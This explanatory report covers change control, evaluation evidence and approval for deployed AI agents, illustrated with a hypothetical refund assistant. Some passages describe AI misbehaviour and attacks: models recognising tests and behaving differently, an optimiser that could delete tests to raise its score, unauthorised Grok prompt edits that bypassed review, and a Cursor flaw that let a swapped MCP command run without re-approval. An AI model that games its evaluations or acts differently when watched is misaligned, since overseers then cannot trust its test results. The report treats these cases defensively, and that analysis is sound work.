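A good reviewer would question two of the entries. The reason given is that staff approved 94% of these claims, but the 60 they did not approve matter more, because the assistant will now have to recognise claims like them by itself. If those claims averaged $110 and the assistant approved them all, the shop would lose $6,600 a quarter. The figure for the greatest loss is accurate but makes the change look safer than it is. The $5,000 ceiling already applied under release 17, but it would have taken 100 false claims of $50 to reach it then, compared with 25 claims of $200 under release 18.

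### Following a change through its dependencies

The request lists the guardrail policy as affected even though nobody edited it. People can easily miss such connections in a system with many agents. Agentic Configuration Management (ACM), the model Quessada-Vial published in August 2026, includes a method for finding them automatically.

ACM represents a configuration as a network of items and the dependencies between them. Each item's impact state is "local" if someone changed the item itself, "propagated" if it depends on a changed item, directly or through others, and "none" otherwise. Each type of dependency has a policy. A blocking dependency passes the impact on, and the affected item may become ineligible for use until someone reassesses it. A warning dependency passes the impact on without directly determining whether the item can stay in use. An informational dependency is only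 a record and passes nothing on.

Suppose the shop also runs a delivery assistant, and a complaints workflow sends each customer to one assistant or the other. The refund assistant's system prompt and guardrail policy both depend on the limit in its tool manifest. The refund assistant depends on all three items, and the workflow depends on both assistants. All these dependencies pass impact on. A developer raises the limit and edits nothing else:

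1. At the start, the tool manifest is local and everything else is none.
2. On the first pass, the system prompt, the guardrail policy and the refund assistant become propagated, because they depend directly on the manifest.
3. On the second pass, the complaints workflow becomes propagated through the refund assistant.
4. On the third pass, no state changes, so the program stops. The delivery assistant is still none.

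The process always ends, because there are finitely many items and an item's state can only rise. The order in which the program visits the items doesn't affect the result. A propagated state means that someone should recheck the item, not that it has failed. Here, staff who checked the system prompt would find a line that still gives the limit as $50. Changing that line is the other edit in release 18. In the workflow, they might find a message telling customers that claims above $50 take two days.

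Quessada-Vial tested the method on a configuration of 11 items, built in three agent frameworks. Narrow and intermediate changes each affected two items, and replacing the model affected five. Compared with inspecting everything, the method reduced the number of elements to check by 61.5% to 84.6%. The evaluation did not measure how much time people saved. Five repetitions of each case gave identical results, as expected from a deterministic program.

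In a separate comparison on a configuration with 13 items and 18 dependencies, a check of direct dependencies alone found six of the nine affected items, while the full method found all nine. But Quessada-Vial built the configuration to contain indirect dependencies, so the direct check was bound to miss some affected items. The comparison shows that the method works as designed, but it doesn't measure how often real systems have such dependencies.

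The method can follow only the dependencies that people or software have recorded. If nobody had recorded that the prompt states the refund limit, the prompt would have stayed at "none". The method also adds little in a small system where everything feeds a single assistant, because every change then affects that assistant.

Narayanan and Nagaraj apply a similar idea to failures, but with a harsher consequence. When one agent fails its tests, every agent that depends on it stops. In their simulation of 17 agents, one failure stopped six others and left ten running. The interruption may be worthwhile for trading systems, but a flag and a quick review would usually be enough for the shop.

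Dependencies can also cross company boundaries, in which case no one may have a full record of them. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses four AI systems from different suppliers. One estimates each patient's surgical risk, and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of the patient's alarms on the ward. The first supplier recalibrates its system on newer patients, a change it had declared in advance. The estimates become more accurate for elderly patients, but a given score now means something slightly different. The alarms may then work less well, even though their supplier has changed nothing.

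### What the law counts as a modification

The hospital example is hard to handle under the EU's AI Act, which judges modifications one system at a time. The Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and requires the provider to carry out a conformity assessment to show that a system meets them. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change, made after the system is on the market or in service, that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment carried out by the provider". The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements or result in "a modification to the intended purpose for which the AI system has been assessed".

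Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. For systems that continue to learn while in use, changes do not count as substantial modifications if they were "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" and appear in the technical documentation. The hospital's first supplier could therefore follow the rules and still make another company's product worse.

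Schnurr, in a series supported by companies including Apple and Microsoft, applies the definition to a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to decide promotions, feeds it performance reviews and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification, and it may take on the legal duties of a provider. Other cases are less clear:

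- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies.
- It retrains the system regularly on the latest twelve months of applications.
- It lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using a setting that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying model, and accuracy changes significantly.

Like the refund limit, the cut-off is a single number that can change a system's risks while the code and training data stay the same. In all these cases, a lot depends on what the initial assessment anticipated, which gives providers a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can.

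The refund assistant is probably not a high-risk system, so it would have no conformity assessment to compare a change with. Schnurr points out that general-purpose systems have the same problem. For its own purposes, the shop can compare changes with the approved manifest of release 17 instead.

These rules do not yet apply. An amending regulation that postpones the high-risk obligations entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The obligations will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

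US law has a more developed system of advance approval for medical devices. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a manufacturer's "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission. The FDA's final December 2024 guidance for AI-enabled devices recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, set out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. A change that departs from the plan can require a new submission.

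The refund shop's manager could use the same kind of plan to approve in advance any refund limit up to $75, provided the boundary tests pass and fraud losses stay below a stated amount. A rise from $50 to $60 would then be routine, while a rise to $200 would still need a full request. The benefit depends on how narrow the plan is, since one that allowed "improvements to refund handling" would cover almost anything.

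California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report must cover matters such as the model's intended uses. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines frontier models as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

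SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", but it does not set a threshold itself. Two developers could therefore make the same change and only one of them have to report it. Outsiders can still compare each developer's conduct with the standard it published.

### Three triggers for disclosure

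Abraham and Bucknall argue that legal terms such as "material change" and "substantial modification" rarely come with clear behavioural thresholds. The European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models include a numerical threshold based on the computing power used for a modification, but Abraham and Bucknall note that it applies mainly to fine-tuning. A provider can rewrite a system prompt or loosen a filter without any training.

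They propose three triggers, each with its own duty for the provider:

- **Capability.** A provider must evaluate the system again in full if a change moves benchmark scores past a threshold, significantly alters what the system refuses on a fixed set of safety tests, or introduces a dangerous capability.
- **Drift.** A provider must update its documentation if the system's responses to a large, fixed set of prompts shift past a threshold. It could measure, for example, how often outputs still follow a required format.
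- **Component.** A provider must log and disclose, within a fixed period, any change to parts such as the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tool access, computing budget or tokenizer.

The proposal judges changes by both behaviour and item, and makes the duty lighter where the evidence of an effect is weaker. It largely leaves out authority, apart from tool access. It also leaves the model's weights off its list of components, so a small weight update that stayed under both thresholds would go unreported, even though a spelling correction in the system prompt would be reported. Adding weights to the list would solve this.

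A provider that knows the test prompts can game any fixed threshold by keeping its answers to them stable while the system changes in other ways. Abraham and Bucknall accept this objection and suggest rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, but they don't expect either to eliminate the problem. They also want legal protection for outside testers, because many providers' terms of service restrict benchmarking. The thresholds are still undecided, and regulators and companies would probably negotiate them.

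Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist because of compliance costs, exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. The component trigger could also overwhelm recipients with notices. If each provider made two component changes every working day, or about 500 a year, a customer with three providers would get about 1,500 notices annually. At ten minutes each, reading them would take about 250 hours. Most would concern changes with no visible effect, so staff would soon stop reading carefully.

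However, a duty to log a change does not oblige anyone to review it. If providers published the notices in a machine-readable format, the shop could run its refund tests automatically whenever one arrived and involve a person only when the results changed. Staff could still use the unread notices later. If the assistant began approving far more refunds one Tuesday, they could look up what the provider had changed on Monday.

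## Evaluation evidence: when a test result still applies

On 6 May, the assistant passed all 212 tests that the shop's test service ran on release 18. If someone rewords the prompt in June, or the provider announces a change to its servers, staff have to decide whether that result still applies. To do so, they need to know what the service tested and how.

An evaluation record is a test result stored with the configuration, test suite, grader and settings that produced it. For release 18, it might contain these entries:

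| Field | Entry | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest digest | 19ac5d | Using release 17's results for release 18 |
| Test suite | Version 9, digest b71f05 | Mistaking easier tests for a better assistant |
| Grader | Version 4, digest 40ce92 | Mistaking lenient grading for a better assistant |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and reasoning effort, as sent | Testing at high effort and serving customers at low effort |
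| Number of runs | 5 per test; a test passes only if all 5 succeed | Counting a lucky answer as a pass |
| Result | 212 passed, 0 failed | |
| Raw logs | Every conversation and tool call, with a digest | Having to trust a score nobody can recheck |
| Date | 6 May | Overlooking what the provider has changed since |
| Run by | The shop's test service | Accepting results from an unknown source |

Song recommends three to five runs per test and counts a safety test as passed only if every run succeeds. This is stricter than a single run, but it can still miss rare faults. If the assistant reveals another customer's address in 2% of runs of a test, five runs will expose the fault only about 10% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing it would require 149 runs.

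*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar record for a prototype registry of agents. Each record refers to one agent version and the digest of its manifest. It holds the test's method, settings, random seeds and environment, along with digests of the outputs, so that someone else can repeat the test. The manifest lists the kinds of evidence to expect and how to judge whether they are fresh. The first experiment, with eight agents and 24 queries, measured how well the registry found a suitable agent, but didn't test whether outsiders could reproduce the evidence.

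### What Inspect's logs contain

Inspect is an open-source framework for running evaluations from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Log Files*, it writes a log for every task it evaluates. A task is a set of test cases together with the means of running and grading them. The log format, documented in AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, covers most of an evaluation record:

| Evaluation record | Inspect's log |
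|---|---|
| Manifest digest | No dedicated field, but free-form metadata can hold one |
| Test suite | Task version; dataset name, location and case identifiers; no dataset digest |
| Grader | Names and settings of the scorers |
| Sampling settings | Settings at launch, plus any changes during the run |
| Number of runs | Number of "epochs", or passes through the test cases |
| Raw logs | Messages, outputs and events; by default, only the first few raw requests to each model, plus errors |
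| Date | Times of creation, start and completion |
| Run by | No dedicated field, although later edits carry an author |

The link between a test result and the deployed system is easy to lose. Inspect saves the Git commit of the evaluation's own source code and a flag for uncommitted edits, but not the edits themselves. If the shop keeps its tests and its application in separate repositories, that commit doesn't identify the prompt that customers get. A developer may also have copied the system prompt into the test file months ago and never updated the copy, in which case the log describes a test of an old prompt. The log records the model only by name, and if that name is an alias, it may later point to a different version.

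The shop can fix much of this with the metadata field. Its test program should load the release from the test environment, compute the manifest's digest and write it to the log before the first test starts. Software should do this because people forget. The field was empty in the pipeline Azarang examined, so the software also needs a check that the field is filled in.

Inspect also lets staff mark results as invalid, with a time and, optionally, an author and a reason, and reruns those cases the next time someone runs the evaluation set. This is close to what a team needs when a change makes an old result unreliable. However, the log format doesn't connect invalidation to changes in a deployed system, so the shop would have to write a program that marks the affected results when a new manifest appears.

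### The argument for reusing a result

A team that reran every test after every change would never have to reuse a result. But long agent tasks cost money, and some evidence, such as a week of attempted fraud by a hired specialist, is too slow to repeat for every edit. The argument for reuse has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Release 17 passed the test.
2. Release 18 differs from release 17 only in the refund limit and one line of the prompt.
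3. Neither difference affects what the test measured.
4. Therefore release 18 would pass the test too.

The evaluation record supports the first premise. Comparing the two manifests supports the second, but doesn't account for any changes the provider may have made. The third premise is the weakest because no digest provides evidence about it.

For some tests, the third premise follows from how the system works. Suppose a test sends the application a prewritten tool call for another customer's order and checks that the application rejects it. No model runs during this test, so rewording the prompt can't affect the result. If the relevant code and permissions haven't changed, the shop can safely reuse it.

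The model receives the whole prompt on every call, so editing a line about refund limits could affect an answer about delivery times. Song observes that fixing one case in a long prompt routinely breaks another. Experience with past edits offers only limited reassurance. If 20 prompt edits left the privacy test results unchanged, the true share of edits that affect those results could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

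Azarang's condition of evidence continuity rules out this kind of reuse because it requires evidence from the configuration that goes live. A less strict team could allow it as a visible exception, keeping the old result's original digest and date and recording why the change shouldn't matter. The team shouldn't attach release 18's digest to a test of release 17, because that would hide the assumption from the approver.

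Even if the manifest hasn't changed, a test result from a hosted model becomes less reliable over time because the provider can alter its serving software. The shop could have results that depend on the model expire after, say, 90 days, and rerun a small sample of tests every night to catch changes sooner.

### Three changes to Claude Code

A case from spring 2026 shows that a careful company can release a harmful change after weeks of clean test results. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had complained that its work was getting worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not the API through which other companies call the models.

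On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results but much shorter waits on most tasks. A message in the product explained the change, and users could choose a higher setting, but most kept the default. After more complaints, Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

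On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to make it cheaper to resume old sessions. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the program was meant to delete the model's earlier reasoning once. Because of a bug, it deleted the older reasoning again on every later turn. The model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also prevented the program from reusing stored input, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

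The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

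On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to make its new model, Opus 4.7, less wordy. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

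The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Someone who complained on 1 April might have had the lower effort setting, the deleted reasoning, both or neither. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems.

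InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that internal evaluations caught none of the three problems, which seems too harsh about the effort setting. Anthropic's tests did detect a loss of quality there, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. A better test suite wouldn't have prevented that decision, though a gradual release might have brought the complaints in sooner. The tests missed the other two problems because they didn't adequately cover sessions resumed after an hour or the kind of work that the length limit harmed.

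InfoQ also describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing files first. Logs of real work can show such a change even if nobody has written a test for it.

Anthropic announced several controls:

- It will run a broad set of evaluations, separately for each model, on every change to Claude Code's system prompt.
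- It will continue to test the effect of individual prompt lines, and has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit.
- Its developers now have guidance to apply model-specific instructions only to the model they are meant for.
- Any change that might reduce intelligence will get a trial period, a broader set of evaluations and a gradual release.
- More staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code.
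- Its automated code reviewer will see more of the surrounding code. When Anthropic gave the reviewer the relevant repositories, it found the March bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6.

Requiring staff to use the public version is the control most closely tied to evaluation records. A test of an internal build with extra experiments switched on is evidence about that build, whose manifest would have a different digest from the public version's.

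### How many tasks it takes to detect a small drop

A drop of 3% is hard to detect even with tests that cover the right behaviour. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks in its evaluation or say whether it means 3% of the earlier score or three percentage points. Suppose the shop has a second, harder test suite. Release 17 succeeds on 80% of the tasks, and a new version would succeed on 77% in the long run.

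Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a suite as a sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. A score therefore varies by chance, depending on which tasks are in the sample. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. With one run per task, Miller's formula for the number of tasks needed comes to:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

Here d is the drop to detect (0.03), and V is the variance of the difference on one task. The figure 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a drop of that size.

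If each version is tested on its own random set of tasks, V is the sum of the two versions' variances, 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23, or about 0.337. The shop would then need about 2,900 tasks per version. With only 500 per version, the standard error of the difference is √(0.337/500), or 2.6 percentage points. A true drop of three points is barely larger than that, so the shop would have only about a 21% chance of detecting it.

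The shop needs far fewer tasks if it gives both versions the same ones. Most tasks will have the same outcome for both versions, because they are either easy for both or too hard for both. Suppose the outcome changes on 10% of tasks, with 6.5% going from pass to fail and 3.5% from fail to pass. V then falls to 0.10 − 0.03², or about 0.099, and the shop needs about 860 tasks.

| | Separate tasks for each version | Same tasks, 10% of outcomes flip |
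|---|---|---|
| Tasks per version for 80% power | About 2,900 | About 860 |
| Standard error with 500 tasks | 2.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Chance of detecting the drop with 500 tasks | 21% | 57% |

Song and *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) both analyse paired results with McNemar's test, which counts only the flips. With 860 tasks, the shop would expect about 56 flips from pass to fail and 30 from fail to pass. If the change had no effect, flips in each direction would be equally likely. In the version Song uses, the statistic is (|56 − 30| − 1)² / (56 + 30), or 7.3. This exceeds 3.84, the threshold at the 5% level, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

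Some results flip even when nothing has changed, because the model's output varies from run to run. The shop can measure this by running release 17 twice on the same tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a comparison to check its method, since two samples from the same model should show no real difference. If the shop's test program reports a real difference, the fault is in the program or the statistics.

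Averaging several runs of each task reduces this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that variation between runs is typically larger than variation from the choice of questions, so averaging repeated runs can make differences several times smaller detectable. In one of Miller's worked examples, a 198-question test with one answer per question can detect a difference of 13.2 percentage points or more, and collecting ten answers per question lowers that threshold to 7.5.

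Miller advises against lowering the temperature as a shortcut, because it changes the model's behaviour and can even increase the variation between questions. A test at a temperature of 0 also doesn't evaluate the deployed assistant if that assistant runs at 1.

Related tasks, such as ten rewordings of the same complaint about a broken lamp, provide less information than the same number of independent tasks. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large after accounting for questions that share a passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift* cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. A reported error bar of one point should then be between 1.7 and 2.5 points.

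Broad test suites, by contrast, tend to produce false alarms. If a team runs 20 independent evaluations, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Anthropic's drop appeared in one evaluation out of a broader set, so it could be due to chance. That is less likely because the drop appeared for two models, though both presumably took the same tasks. Removing the instruction was still sensible, since Anthropic gave up only some brevity.

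A result of "no significant change" also doesn't show that nothing changed. If two versions had equal pass rates on the shop's 212 tests but different outcomes on 10% of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from a 4.3-point fall to a 4.3-point rise. A team that allows a margin of three points couldn't rule out a larger drop. It should require the whole interval to fall within the margin, which would take about 430 tasks under the same assumptions. More weeks of testing would only reduce noise, because a suite with no long explanations can't show that a length limit harms them.

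### Choosing what to run again

Since full retesting is expensive, many teams run only some of the tests. Song suggests running 5% to 15% of the test cases for each proposed change, including every safety test, every test of the rule being modified, all previously fixed failures and a small sample of ordinary cases. The full suite runs before release. Song also insists on testing with the real model, because a cheaper substitute may follow instructions differently.

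*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed suite that runs automatically after a change of model, provider, prompt templates or search ranking, or after a major update to the documents. The suite checks for new factual errors, weaker refusals or leaks, and allows the wording to differ. The list of triggers is too short for an agent. It would have triggered a test of the Claude Code length limit, but it omits reasoning effort and context management, which caused the other two problems. Running the suite after any change to the release manifest would be safer.

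The choice of tests also determines how precisely a team can locate a problem. *CASPER* (2026) builds on earlier work arguing that an overall average can hide a regression, but that one failed case is too little evidence of one because model outputs vary. It therefore groups related cases into slices and uses the change to decide which slices to run first. For release 18, the slice of claims between $50 and $200 should run before the slice on lamp care.

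A higher overall pass rate can hide new failures. In a constructed example from Song, a prompt edit raises an agent's pass rate from 91% to 93.5% across 200 cases, but the agent now publishes personal data in 3 of the 20 cases that test for it. Those failures are enough to block the release because the rule against publishing personal data allows none.

A team can find out which part of a prompt causes a problem by removing one line at a time and rerunning the tests, as Anthropic did. A 40-line prompt has 41 versions to test, including the original. With 860 tasks per version, the team would need 35,260 runs.

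Removing one line at a time can miss effects that involve two lines. Suppose the refund assistant's prompt includes both "Be brief" and "Keep replies under 100 words". If either line alone is enough to make the assistant leave out the returns address, removing just one won't bring the address back, and a reader of the results could wrongly conclude that both lines are harmless. Testing every pair would add 780 versions and about 670,000 runs.

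Release 18 has the same problem in reverse, because neither of its two edits does much by itself. The invented figures below show the share of valid $120 claims that the assistant pays without involving a person:

| | Prompt gives the limit as $50 | Prompt gives the limit as $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool allows $50 | 0% | 0% |
| Tool allows $200 | 5% | 90% |

Changing only the prompt has no effect on payments, and changing only the tool adds five percentage points, but changing both adds 90. A team that tested each edit separately and added up the effects would underestimate the change by 85 points, which is the interaction between the two edits. Combinations of old and new versions also need testing if they could briefly go live. With the new prompt and the old tool, for example, the assistant might promise a customer a refund that the application then doesn't pay.

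*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* systematically tests combinations of format, persona and urgency instructions. Its 27 conditions, run on 164 coding problems with five models, require 22,140 evaluations. Each added kind of instruction multiplies the number of conditions, so the shop should use this method only for parts it has reason to think interact, such as a limit and the sentence that describes it.

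### When the tests change

One of the shop's 212 tests, on the $120 refund, needs a new expected result for release 18. If the shop compared release 17's score on the old suite with release 18's score on the new one, a difference could come from the assistant or from the tests. Song therefore treats a revised suite as a new version and runs both releases on it. Release 17 is expected to fail the revised refund test, so the shop should compare the releases on the other 211 tests and check the refund test separately.

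A change to the grader is easier to handle if the team has kept raw logs. For example, if the grader has been marking polite refusals as failures, the team can fix it and regrade the saved conversations from both releases without running the assistant again. If the grader is itself a model, the team should also keep a set of conversations that people have graded, and check each new version of the grader to see that its grades still match theirs.

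Song never allows an optimiser, a program that rewrites prompts or settings to raise a score, to change the acceptance criteria it is scored against. If it could edit the tests, deleting a difficult one might be the easiest way to raise its score. A developer with a deadline faces the same temptation, so the rule makes sense for people too. The shop can enforce it by giving the program permission to edit prompts but not tests, and by requiring a second person's approval when a developer edits both.

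Sometimes the test itself is wrong, as with the $120 refund. The optimiser or developer can then report it, and whoever owns the requirement decides what to do. Song allows people to retire obsolete tests through a formal review, but never to drop a failing test just to get a release approved.

Tuning a prompt until it handles the known cases and little else is a subtler way to make a test result misleading. Song keeps some cases hidden from the people and programs that write prompts. If someone has to look at a hidden case to diagnose a failure, that case moves to the ordinary suite and a new hidden case replaces it.

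Song also turns every production failure into a permanent test. This protects against repeating old mistakes, but over the years it fills the suite with unusual incidents, so the overall pass rate is a poor measure of how the assistant treats an ordinary customer. To measure that, the shop can keep a separate, regularly refreshed sample of everyday conversations.

### Safety cases with expiry dates

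A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks this broad claim into narrower ones and supports each with evidence. Keeping a safety case up to date is difficult, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) listed when and how developers should update one after deployment as an open research question.

Evaluation records suggest a partial answer. Each piece of evidence can list the configuration items it depends on, with their digests, and a date after which it needs renewal. When a new manifest appears, a program compares the digests and flags any claim whose evidence no longer matches. Here is part of a safety case for the refund assistant after the change to release 18:

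| Claim | Evidence from release 17 | Depends on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The application never pays a refund above the limit | Permission tests that run without the model | Application code, tool manifest, guardrail policy | Expired: tool manifest changed |
| The assistant does not reveal other customers' orders | Privacy tests | Whole manifest | Expired: prompt and tool manifest changed |
| False claims cost less than $500 a week | Last quarter's losses | Whole manifest | Expired: prompt and tool manifest changed |
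| Staff can switch off refunds within five minutes | Drill on 2 April | Application code; six-month limit | Current until 2 October |

The broad claim that the assistant is safe enough to handle refunds depends on all four, so it also loses its support. An expired claim may still be true, but the shop currently has no matching evidence for it, so someone has to renew the evidence or justify reusing the old result.

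The shop can rerun the permission and privacy tests in minutes. The claim about losses is harder to support, because nobody can know what fraudsters will do with a $200 limit until some customers have it. For the first week, the shop could have release 18 handle only 5% of conversations and make a narrower claim about losses, then use the results to support the full release.

The main practical problem is too many flags, since even a spelling correction in the prompt would cause most of the safety case to expire. As with providers' change notices, automatic retests can handle the routine flags, so people need to review only the failed retests and the claims that no test can renew.

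The program also checks only whether the evidence matches the configuration, not whether a claim is still strong enough. For example, a claim that losses can't exceed $5,000 a day would stay current even though release 18 makes that limit much easier to reach.

### When the model suspects a test

A test result applies to real use only if the configuration behaves the same way in both. It may not, even if every digest matches, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

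Recognising a test is separate from behaving differently because of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which discusses Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, calls this recognition "evaluation awareness". It uses "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal state during automated behavioural audits and, in 43% of the transcripts, found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a concrete choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%.

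cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. This matters for anyone using the results. A model that becomes more careful in tests makes them too optimistic, while one that treats a test as a game might take risks it would avoid with real customers. The 43% also comes from audits of the model's conduct, so it doesn't carry over directly to ordinary refund tests.

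The shop's test environment may itself contain clues that the model is being tested. If the refund tool returns a message from "test-payments", for example, that name will be in the model's input. The shop can remove such clues and replace invented customer conversations with recorded ones.

It can also run the same claims twice, once unchanged and once with a note that this is a test. If the assistant approves 40% of doubtful claims with the note and 60% without it, being told about the test changes its behaviour, and the 40% figure is a poor guide to real use. Equal results would be less informative, because the assistant might have treated both runs as tests.

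## Approval: who agreed to what, and in what order

Release 18 has passed its tests, but a test result doesn't authorise anyone to put it live. Someone has to decide, and the approval record states who allowed which release, within what scope, when, and on what evidence. An approval is valid if it has four parts:

- an entitled person, meaning someone with authority over this kind of change;
- a named release, identified by its digest;
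- a stated scope, such as the share of customers and the dates;
- evidence that existed before the decision.

These parts follow Azarang's condition of authority continuity. Azarang found no platform or framework that blocks a release when the approval came before its evidence, although most of the CI/CD platforms in the survey keep approval times that would make this easy to check.

### The approval record for release 18

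The change request names the head of customer service as both the requester and a reviewer. This breaks the separation of duties, the rule that nobody should approve a change they requested or made themselves. The head of customer service can explain why the shop needs the higher limit, but someone else has to approve it, so the operations manager takes over as reviewer.

| Part | Entry | A change that would make the approval void |
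|---|---|---|
| People | Operations manager and fraud specialist | A developer signs because the fraud specialist is on leave |
| Release | 19ac5d | Someone corrects a comma in the prompt, so the manifest has a new digest |
| Scope | Live use, up to 5% of conversations, 11 to 18 May | The team starts with 20% |
| Evidence | Test results of 6 May and a hired tester's fraud attempts of 8 May, each with its digest | The fraud attempts finish on 12 May |
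| Decision | Approved at 10:15 on 11 May | Someone moves the decision to 5 May, before either test |

If an approval is void, the release program should block deployment until the right people have approved what is actually going out. The release itself may be fine. If the only change is a corrected comma, approving it again might take an automatic test run and two minutes of their time.

The approval covers only the first week of the planned rollout, because on 11 May there is no data yet on fraud losses from live use. A second approval on 18 May can cite that week's losses. The managers could instead approve both stages at once, on the condition that losses stay below $500. That works when a program can check the condition, but not when a person has to interpret the results.

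The times have to come from the approval system or a log, since people who type in their own times can backdate them.

### Entitlement: three changes to Grok

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, had a review process for prompt changes in May 2025, and someone got around it. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat quotes at length, someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of Grok's reply bot on the social network X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) mentions one about a picture of a dog and another about a baseball player.

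xAI announced that it would publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and set up a monitoring team that works around the clock. Only the added checks deal with entitlement, while the other two measures help people notice a bad change once it is live. xAI didn't say who made the change or how that person avoided review, so outsiders can't tell whether the new checks would have stopped it. Grok's own posts blamed a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's output is poor evidence of what happened inside the company.

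Three months earlier, an employee had changed Grok's prompt without approval, telling it to ignore sources that accuse Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin, who said the employee thought the change would help and made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Users spotted the line in Grok's prompt, and xAI removed it.

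Babuschkin also said that the system was working as it should. Users did detect the change, but one person had still been able to release a political instruction to the public. The Decoder adds that Grok's answers to the same questions stayed softer after xAI removed the line, and suggests that xAI may have been using other controls, such as fine-tuning. If this guess is right, a review process that covered only the prompt would have missed those changes.

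The July 2025 Grok incident may not have involved anyone who lacked the authority to make the change. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update to upstream code, at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, unexpectedly restored old instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Grok posted antisemitic messages, and the update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot.

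The published explanation doesn't cover who approved the update. Whoever wrote the update may have been authorised to change that code, and a reviewer may have read it without realising that it would alter the prompt. Approvers should therefore see the assembled prompt before and after a change, even when nobody has edited the prompt file.

### The named release: a flaw in Cursor

In Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, a project can include a file that lists MCP servers and the command that starts each one. Cursor prompts the user to approve a server the first time it appears. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor tied this approval to the server's name. If someone with access to a shared project later changed the command listed under that name, Cursor ran the new command without prompting the user again.

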